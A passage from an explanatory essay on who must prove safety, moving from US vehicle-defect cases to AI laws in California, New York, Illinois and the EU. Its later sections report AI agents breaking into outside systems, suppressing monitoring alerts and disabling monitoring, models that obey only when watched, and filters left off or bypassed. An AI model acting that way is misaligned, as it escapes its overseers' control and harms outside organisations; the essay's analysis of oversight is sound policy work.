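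A wheel should last as long as the truck, so the government could make its case by showing a significant number of failures. It didn't need to find a crack in the metal or a mistake in the design. Both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion would then pass to GM, which would have to prove that the failures came from gross abuse it could not have foreseen. For a part that wears out, such as a tyre, the government would also have to rule out ordinary wear to make its case.

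This would be hard for GM. One of its lawyers had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and a plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although GM had calculated a maximum of only 6,700 with these wheels. But some of the government's witnesses had described very heavy loads, including one that brought a truck's total weight to 9,700 pounds, so the court sent the case back for trial to let GM try to prove its excuse.

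The court's reasoning differs from the old rule about facts that only one side knows, because GM had no special knowledge of how each owner loaded his truck. Leventhal thought the presumption matched how people use vehicles, and that the government couldn't feasibly prove, for every broken wheel, that nobody had ever grossly overloaded the truck.

By then, nearly seven years had passed since Nader's letter. Congress had recently allowed the agency to make companies warn owners while a lawsuit continued, but not to make them pay for repairs before it ended. Leventhal cited figures showing that about 75% of owners had responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay.

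### The X-car case

In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (Starr, 1988), the government tried to use the *Wheels* rule to show that the brakes on GM's 1980 X-cars, a family of compact cars, were defective, and lost. It alleged that the rear wheels tended to lock too early during braking, which could make the car spin.

The evidence looked strong. Twelve drivers testified that their cars had spun or fishtailed, another 41 gave similar accounts in depositions, and NHTSA said it had more than 4,000 complaints. GM's documents showed that its engineers had found a rear-brake lock-up problem before the cars went on sale. One senior vice-president had asked, "How can GM put out such a system?"

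GM replied mainly with test results. The two sides tested a total of 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars, and the X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels first. NHTSA's own tests had the same result. Nobody could find a physical cause for the drivers' experiences or reproduce them under controlled conditions. More than four-fifths of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

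The number of complaints was also misleading. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and about 53 million people saw it. NHTSA did not tell the networks that the test driver was on a slippery surface and had instructions not to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid. In the two weeks after the broadcast, GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding than in the previous three and a half years. Before it, they had received only 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars that GM had left as they were, or roughly one for every 5,000 cars. NHTSA had closed investigations of other models with similar rates.

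The appeal court accepted that the trial judge had treated the complaints as enough to make GM respond. But the burden of persuasion stayed with the government, which had not shown that the cars, rather than the drivers or the roads, caused the skids. However, the court said that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case, and that NHTSA didn't have to supply an engineering explanation, although a judge could take the lack of one into account.

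The trial took 113 days in court, and the judge's decision came more than three and a half years after the government sued. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported in 1990 that NHTSA had closed one investigation because it lost a federal appeal, probably the one in this case, and had closed three others because they were similar to that investigation.

### When bad outcomes are enough

The two cases came out differently largely because wheels rarely break on trucks without a defect, while all cars sometimes skid. Suppose that in a year, one defect-free truck in a million breaks a wheel and one in 100 skids badly. Among 200,000 such trucks, we would expect 0.2 broken wheels and 2,000 bad skids. Fifty broken wheels would be 250 times the expected number, which would be hard to blame on chance. Fifty reports of skidding would be almost no evidence of a defect, and even 2,000 would be normal.

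The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), read *Wheels* as shifting the burden only after the government shows a significant number of failures that a defect caused. A skid may not be a failure, unlike a broken wheel, which plainly is. NHTSA had faced the same difficulty with Ford transmissions. It had more than 23,000 reports of cars slipping from park into reverse, but it settled without a recall because drivers' own actions might have been partly responsible.

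A count of reports means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance, as with the vaccine reports in *Sanofi Pasteur*. The reports also have to come from comparable sources, since publicity can multiply complaints about one model even when its performance hasn't changed. In the X-car case, the government had GM's internal documents and could test the cars itself, so lack of access doesn't explain why it lost. It might have lost even if GM had borne the burden, because the trial judge thought the test results were conclusive.

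The critic's 40 examples of dangerous advice from an AI model are more like broken wheels, unless users tricked the model into giving that advice, which the developer might call gross abuse. Depression after months of using a chatbot is more like a skid, because depression is common anyway. If her examples went viral, people would send her more, even if the model had not become more dangerous.

### Early-warning reports and the ignition switch

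Congress required manufacturers to report more after the Ford-Firestone failures. Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, were losing their treads at high speed, and some of the cars rolled over. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had begun replacing them in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but the law didn't require it to tell NHTSA. The TREAD Act, passed in 2000 within months of Firestone's American recall, made manufacturers report such foreign campaigns.

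Manufacturers now have to report foreign recalls and send NHTSA regular early-warning data. Every three months, large vehicle makers report claims of death and injury, along with the number of complaints, warranty claims and field reports for each major vehicle system. They must do this even if they don't think anything is wrong. They also report how many vehicles they have made, so NHTSA can calculate rates and compare models, as it needed to with the X-car. The public sees less of this data because NHTSA keeps the complaint and warranty figures confidential.

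Safety data doesn't help much if nobody works out what it means, as happened with GM's ignition switch. The switch, used in cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. This turned off the engine and power steering, and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM had known for about a decade that the cars could stall this way, but treated it as an inconvenience to customers, not a safety defect. It also trained employees to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports.

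NHTSA considered opening an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010 but decided against it both times. Its staff had noticed that airbags were failing to inflate but didn't understand that the switch could disable them. A Wisconsin state trooper had made the connection in a 2007 crash report, and NHTSA had a copy. The defect was finally exposed by a lawsuit brought by the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010. Their engineer compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number.

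GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in early 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $35 million, the maximum at the time and about two hours of its revenue. A penalty that small gave companies little financial reason to report early. In 2015 GM paid another $900 million to resolve a criminal case, and Congress tripled the maximum civil penalty. GM had supplied data under the TREAD Act, but the more important information was in its engineering files, and the government didn't know what to ask for.

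### The crash-reporting order and Cruise

Quarterly totals arrive too late and contain too little detail for automated driving, where a software change can affect thousands of cars overnight. NHTSA says it issued its 2021 crash-reporting order because timely notice of crashes had been limited and had varied between manufacturers.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since that June, covers driver assistance systems, such as Autopilot, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. Companies must report a crash within five days if either type of system was engaged and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed away, and companies must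 report many less serious crashes monthly.

The order lasts three years and requires a company to report what it learns from the news or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and covered driver-assistance crashes in which the only reportable result was that a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the reduced coverage and said NHTSA had done too little about under-reporting.

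The first major test of the order was a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said Cruise had not shown it the full video and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this account of the video. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

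The reporting order let the federal government punish Cruise for its omission without proving that the car was defective. But Cruise lost far more from California's suspension than from the fines. California required a permit for driverless cars, so the state could stop Cruise from operating them without first proving a defect in court.

### Recent investigations

The order now produces many crash reports, but the public can't learn much from them about what caused the crashes. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles people drove with the system on, so the rise could reflect more driving, more danger, or both. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a company whose cars automatically send back crash data will learn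 of more crashes than one whose cars don't.

The order also defines "engaged" broadly, to include a system that was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and even a failed attempt to turn it on. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers a crash that killed a Pennsylvania school board member. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version of the report omitted important details. Hill and Parkinson (2026) ran into the same problem in November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. NHTSA can see the redacted parts, so the redactions hinder outside critics more than the agency.

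NHTSA is running several investigations of Tesla. In October 2025 it opened one into 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a car ran a red light at a junction and hit another vehicle. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) describes a separate investigation opened in June 2026 after a Tesla using an automated feature crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman.

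The other main recent case concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which recalled its cars in December 2025 because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car.

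*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 school-bus violations by Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, but police don't see every violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Waymo could give a better answer by searching its recordings for every encounter with a stopped school bus and reporting how often its cars passed one.

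The case against Waymo should be easier to prove than the X-car case. A robotaxi has no human driver to blame, and as evidence of a defect, passing a stopped school bus is more like a broken wheel than a skid. NHTSA would still have to show that there were more than a trivial number of violations and that they created an unreasonable risk.

### Why most recalls are called voluntary

Companies start most recalls without an order from NHTSA. Some find the defect themselves, while others act because the agency is investigating. In June 2026, for example, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that might drive past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The law calls such recalls voluntary, but once a company determines that its vehicle has a safety defect, it must notify owners and fix the defect.

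The company may also disagree with NHTSA but recall the vehicles anyway to avoid a dispute. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings for drivers using Autopilot. It said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation. A software update is cheap to deliver, while a formal dispute brings bad publicity and legal costs, and a company that loses could be penalized for having acted too late.

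NHTSA also has reasons to settle. It has limited staff, and after the X-car case it knew that years of work could end in defeat. A negotiated recall gets repairs to owners sooner, but NHTSA may have to accept a weaker remedy than it wanted. In April 2024 it opened another investigation into whether Tesla's Autopilot update had done enough.

Calling a recall voluntary can also have legal consequences. GM recalled some X-cars in 1981 and 1983 under pressure from NHTSA. The government later complained that those recalls were inadequate and that a notice to owners had left out the agency's hotline. Starr wrote that the recalls were "perhaps coerced as a practical matter" but voluntary in law. Because the government had never proved a defect, GM had no legal duty to conduct them, and the rules for carrying out a recall did not apply.

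## What do AI laws now require developers to show?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish a plan for managing the worst risks of their models, follow that plan and report serious incidents. None of these laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe. Developers also write their own standards, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles against standards that the government writes.

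The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, and it lets the European Commission demand the results and fine a company that doesn't supply them. But a company can release such a model without the Commission's approval.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model that first took 7 × 10^25 operations to train would cross the line if the company spent another 4 × 10^25 improving it. The heaviest duties apply only to a developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous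 year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and responds to incidents
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played
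- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance

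Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, such as a biological weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law would therefore give almost nothing to the critic with 40 examples of dangerous advice. Even if one of the users had died, the developer would normally have no duty to report the death.

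A duty to follow a plan is also different from a duty to make a safe model. Suppose a developer promises that before each release it will run 20 tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons. If it runs only 19, it has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. If another developer promises only "appropriate testing", runs one weak test and releases a dangerous model, the state would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

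Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a legislature acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by generating evidence for later rules. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify the disclosures. The slogan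 "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom.

So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports developers send it, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company, test a model or see the data behind a summary. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as admitting that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

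Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents, and they call SB 53 a first step. That is fair, but their case for it depends on a later law building on it. If a regulator receives only summaries it can't check, it learns only what companies chose to write, which is a poor basis for deciding what the next law should require.

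### Proving a violation of SB 53

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the penalty. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic information about each model, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

SB 53 leaves the usual burden of persuasion in place. The state must convince a court that the developer missed a report, misled the public or departed from its framework. The state can easily prove that a report is missing, but a departure from a framework is harder to prove because the company holds the records of what it did. SB 53 creates no special power to demand those records, so the Attorney General has to rely on ordinary investigative subpoenas and, after suing, on discovery.

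A misleading statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The statute doesn't specify who must prove this. Courts often put the burden on whoever relies on an exception, as the Supreme Court did with the railway's licence to cut timber. The developer also knows best why it believed the statement.

SB 53 does shift the burden of persuasion to the developer in one kind of case, where a whistleblower claims retaliation. Suppose an engineer responsible for managing safety risks tells the Attorney General that her employer has broken this law, and is fired a month later. She must show that her report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If the jury thinks there is only a 60% chance that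 it would have, she wins. This protects someone who may have evidence of danger, but the state still has to prove the violation she reported.

### New York and Illinois

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share a core template. Most provisions of the two newer laws are not yet in force.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, is closer to California's SB 53 than earlier versions were, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also register with a new office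 in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. The office can write rules requiring further reports, so New York may eventually require more than California does.

Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Registration begins in January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material the auditor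 reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Each year the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor would probably catch a developer that promised 20 tests and ran 19, but would have little basis for faulting one that promised only "appropriate testing", because the audit covers compliance, not the model's safety. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and the state may see only the redacted report.

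Both laws rule out private lawsuits over violations. In all three states, the public can report critical safety incidents, but the agencies must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act contains a narrow presumption against developers. Under Article 51, EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The American threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

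The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 52, it can offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. It might show that it trained the model so inefficiently that much smaller models perform just as well. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the presumption stands. The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion, but only on whether the extra duties apply. It can keep the model on the market, and the presumption is not a finding that the model is dangerous.

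The extra duties are to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to keep the model secure. A developer can show that it complies by following an EU code of practice. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

The code comes closer than SB 53 to making the developer prove something about safety, but much still depends on standards the developer sets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the code lets companies define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk.

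### High-risk uses

Separate rules cover AI systems in sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and assisting in robotic surgery as examples. For many of these uses, the developer first decides whether its own system is high-risk. Under Article 6, a system on the list of sensitive uses can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The developer must document that judgement before selling the system and give the document to a national authority on request. An authority with good reason to doubt the judgement must investigate.

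Most developers of systems on that list can also certify their own compliance, much as carmakers do. But these duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### The Commission's power to demand evidence

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

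A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same for breaking the underlying rules, so a developer can't lower it by refusing to answer questions about a violation. But the Commission must prove the failure, and it can't presume from a refusal that the model is unsafe, whereas a court can presume a defect from a refusal under the new product liability directive.

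The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Euronews report *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that EU investigations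 of both companies were likely.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that putting a model on the market triggers many of the Act's duties, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

The table compares the four sets of rules, using the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk.

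| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audit in 2028 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| What a large developer must disclose | Framework, risk summaries, incidents | The same, plus a registration | The same as New York, plus an audit report | Technical documents, incidents, a summary of training data |
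| What it must prove | Nothing about safety | Nothing about safety | Nothing about safety | That its model is an exception, or that its own way of complying is adequate |
| Who checks | The Attorney General, if something prompts a case | A new state office and the Attorney General | An auditor the developer pays, then the state | The AI Office |
| Who must prove a violation | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The Commission |
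| Maximum penalty for not supplying a required document | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Presumptions that help developers

A legislature can also write a presumption in the developer's favour, as Colorado did in its 2024 act on AI systems that help decide things such as who gets a job or a loan. The act required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. If the state's attorney general sued, the court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it had complied with the act's documentation and disclosure duties and the attorney general's rules. The state would then have to rebut the presumption. Colorado's legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 while it debated a rewrite, so the 2024 text shows how such a presumption works but may not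 reflect Colorado's present law.

Whether the presumption makes sense depends on how well the required documents distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose 95% of careful developers complete them, but only 30% of careless ones do. Careful developers are then about three times as likely to complete the documents, so completion is useful evidence of care. If 90% of careless developers also complete them because they are easy to produce, completion is almost no evidence of care, yet the state still has to overcome the presumption.

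Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an official European technical standard is similarly presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

A safe harbour can be stronger than a rebuttable presumption. Under one bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would be "deemed to have complied" with part of the bill if it agreed to the requirements of the EU's code of practice or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. That wording seems to leave the state nothing to rebut. The Illinois law that passed has a more limited safe harbour. A developer can comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require equivalent audits, and breaking them would also violate the Illinois law.

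### Models that regulators don't know about

All these laws work best for models that people outside the company can use, because customers complain about them, researchers test them and journalists write about them. Models used only by the company's own staff get none of this scrutiny, and Kwon and Casper note that they may also have fewer safeguards. Some comply with any request, and some can run code on company servers or start training other models.

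As a result, regulators often can't demand information about a company's models until they know a law applies, but they need that information to know whether it does. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but the department would have to know which developers to ask. Registration in New York and Illinois will help, though the form identifies the company and its owners but doesn't list its models.

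SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use, and Kwon and Casper consider them the most explicit of the laws they studied. But developers' frameworks only have to address reviewing a model before the company uses it "extensively" internally, and neither law defines that word. The regular reports to the state summarize "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so if a developer has assessed one internal model and not another, its report may omit the second. This rewards ignorance, as Wagner found in the chemical industry, unless the developer's own framework commits it to assessing every model.

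Internal models also change constantly. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools through February. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company decides whether any single change was important enough to report. The European code has the same weakness. It also requires the most detailed reports only when a developer puts a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's procedures.

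### Records that nobody has to keep

By the time a regulator learns of an incident, the evidence may be gone. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. In California, developers fill in a form with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

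The state laws require developers to keep some documents. If a developer redacts something it publishes, it must keep the original for five years. In Illinois, a developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Neither rule requires developers to keep the logs of an incident or the version of the model involved.

Suppose an AI agent disables a monitoring system in March. The developer files its report on time, replaces the model in May and deletes the logs in June on its normal schedule. An investigator who arrives in September can read the report but can't reproduce the agent's actions or check whether it had done the same thing before. The developer may have broken no rule in these AI laws, although deleting the logs could count against it in court if it already expected a lawsuit. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk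 systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but that duty is among those the EU postponed.

A rule requiring companies to keep everything would be expensive, and stored conversations create a privacy risk for users. A narrower rule could require a developer, once it discovers a reportable incident, to keep the relevant logs, the exact model version and the safeguard settings until the state decides whether to investigate.

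### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main accusations. The first is that OpenAI misled people about safety. The second is that it became a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Public nuisance is the legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole public shares. Both kinds of claim are far older than SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

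The state bears the burden of persuasion. OpenAI announced that the agent broke in, so the state doesn't need to prove that. For the nuisance claim, it has to show that OpenAI's conduct caused or helped cause a substantial and unreasonable interference with public safety. For the deception claim, it has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead people. An incident at one company doesn't automatically prove either claim.

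Much in California's lawsuit against OpenAI will depend on what the company knew before the attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If an internal email from June warned that agents could escape the test environment, it would be strong evidence for that claim. A June report by outside experts who had tried and failed to escape would help OpenAI. The state also blames the attack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*), so its case would be stronger if it could show that some feasible safeguard would have stopped the agent. OpenAI holds most of the evidence on both points, and the state will need discovery to get it.

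For now, the state is relying partly on what OpenAI has published. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Both appeared after the break-in, so on their own they are weak evidence of what the company knew before it. Using them in court may also lead other developers to publish less. Mandatory reporting reduces that risk, because a company that must disclose a problem can't protect itself by staying quiet. But SB 53 requires little more than summaries.

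OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That argument could help either side. If the other labs had the same problem despite reasonable precautions, OpenAI's conduct looks more reasonable. But if they all knew of the danger, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

Fifteen other states have demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI can refuse such a demand without penalty unless a state backs it with a subpoena or a lawsuit.

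Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT's risks to the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Fraud is harder to prove than the other two because the state generally has to show that OpenAI knew a statement was false. Florida also wants up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer protection law. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion, a thousand times the penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

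## Could AI developers be required to prove safety before release?

None of the AI laws in force makes a developer prove that a model is safe, but many people have proposed rules that would. The proposals differ in what the developer would have to show and in who would judge it. All of them face the problem that nobody has agreed on what would count as a successful trial of a general-purpose AI model, which drug companies don't face to the same degree.

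### From finding no danger to showing safety

One proposal to require proof of safety grew out of a complaint about evaluations, the tests researchers use to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. A contributor to an online forum for AI safety researchers objected that some evaluators would let a company release any model as long as they hadn't found anything wrong with it. That norm puts the burden of persuasion on a small outside team. The contributor wanted companies to present evidence of safety and a government body to review it.

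Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a three-week evaluation has a 40% chance of finding it. If the evaluators bear the burden of proving danger, the company can release the model 60% of the time. If the company bears the burden of proving safety, it needs both a clean result and evidence that the evaluation would probably have found such an ability.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, developed this into a regulatory scheme. The regulator would list the main risks and set an acceptable level for each, and the developer would have to show that it keeps every risk below its level. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They don't give a time period for these figures, and a real rule would need one. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per model per year,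 50 models in use for 20 years could together carry a risk of about 1%. The American nuclear standard they cite does include a time period, requiring reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about how a model behaves, how it works inside and how the developer trained it. To test whether the developer understands how its models work inside, a regulator might give it 100 models that behave identically in a set of tests, some of which follow instructions only when they detect monitoring. The developer would have to identify those models using its tools for examining model internals. The regulator would also consider the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. But in 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's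 case that its model is safe.

### A short safety case

Nobody can run trials of a catastrophe, so a developer who claims that an AI system won't cause one has to break that claim into steps that evidence can support. A safety case sets out those steps.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | On average, fewer than one person a year gets serious help with a biological weapon from the chatbot |
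| Argument | A filter checks every conversation and stops at least 99.9% of dangerous requests, and no more than 500 people a year make one, so the expected number of successes is at most 0.5 |
| Evidence | Engineering records of where the filter runs, 3,000 failed attempts by hired experts to get past it, and a count of dangerous requests in last year's logs |
| Weakest step | Real attackers will do no better than the experts did |

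By the rule of thumb used earlier, 3,000 attempts without a success give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% would succeed. But this holds only if the attempts are independent. If one user finds a wording that defeats the filter and posts it online, all 500 could succeed. The developer could strengthen the case by paying people to keep attacking the filter after release and by showing how quickly it blocks new attacks.

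A safety case can fail even at the step that looks safest, such as the claim that a filter checks every conversation, which a reviewer might easily accept. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its biological-weapon filters off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened one of its February risk ratings. Contractors may be less worrying than anonymous members of the public, but any safety case that relied on the filter covering everyone would have been wrong for most of a year.

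### An FDA for AI

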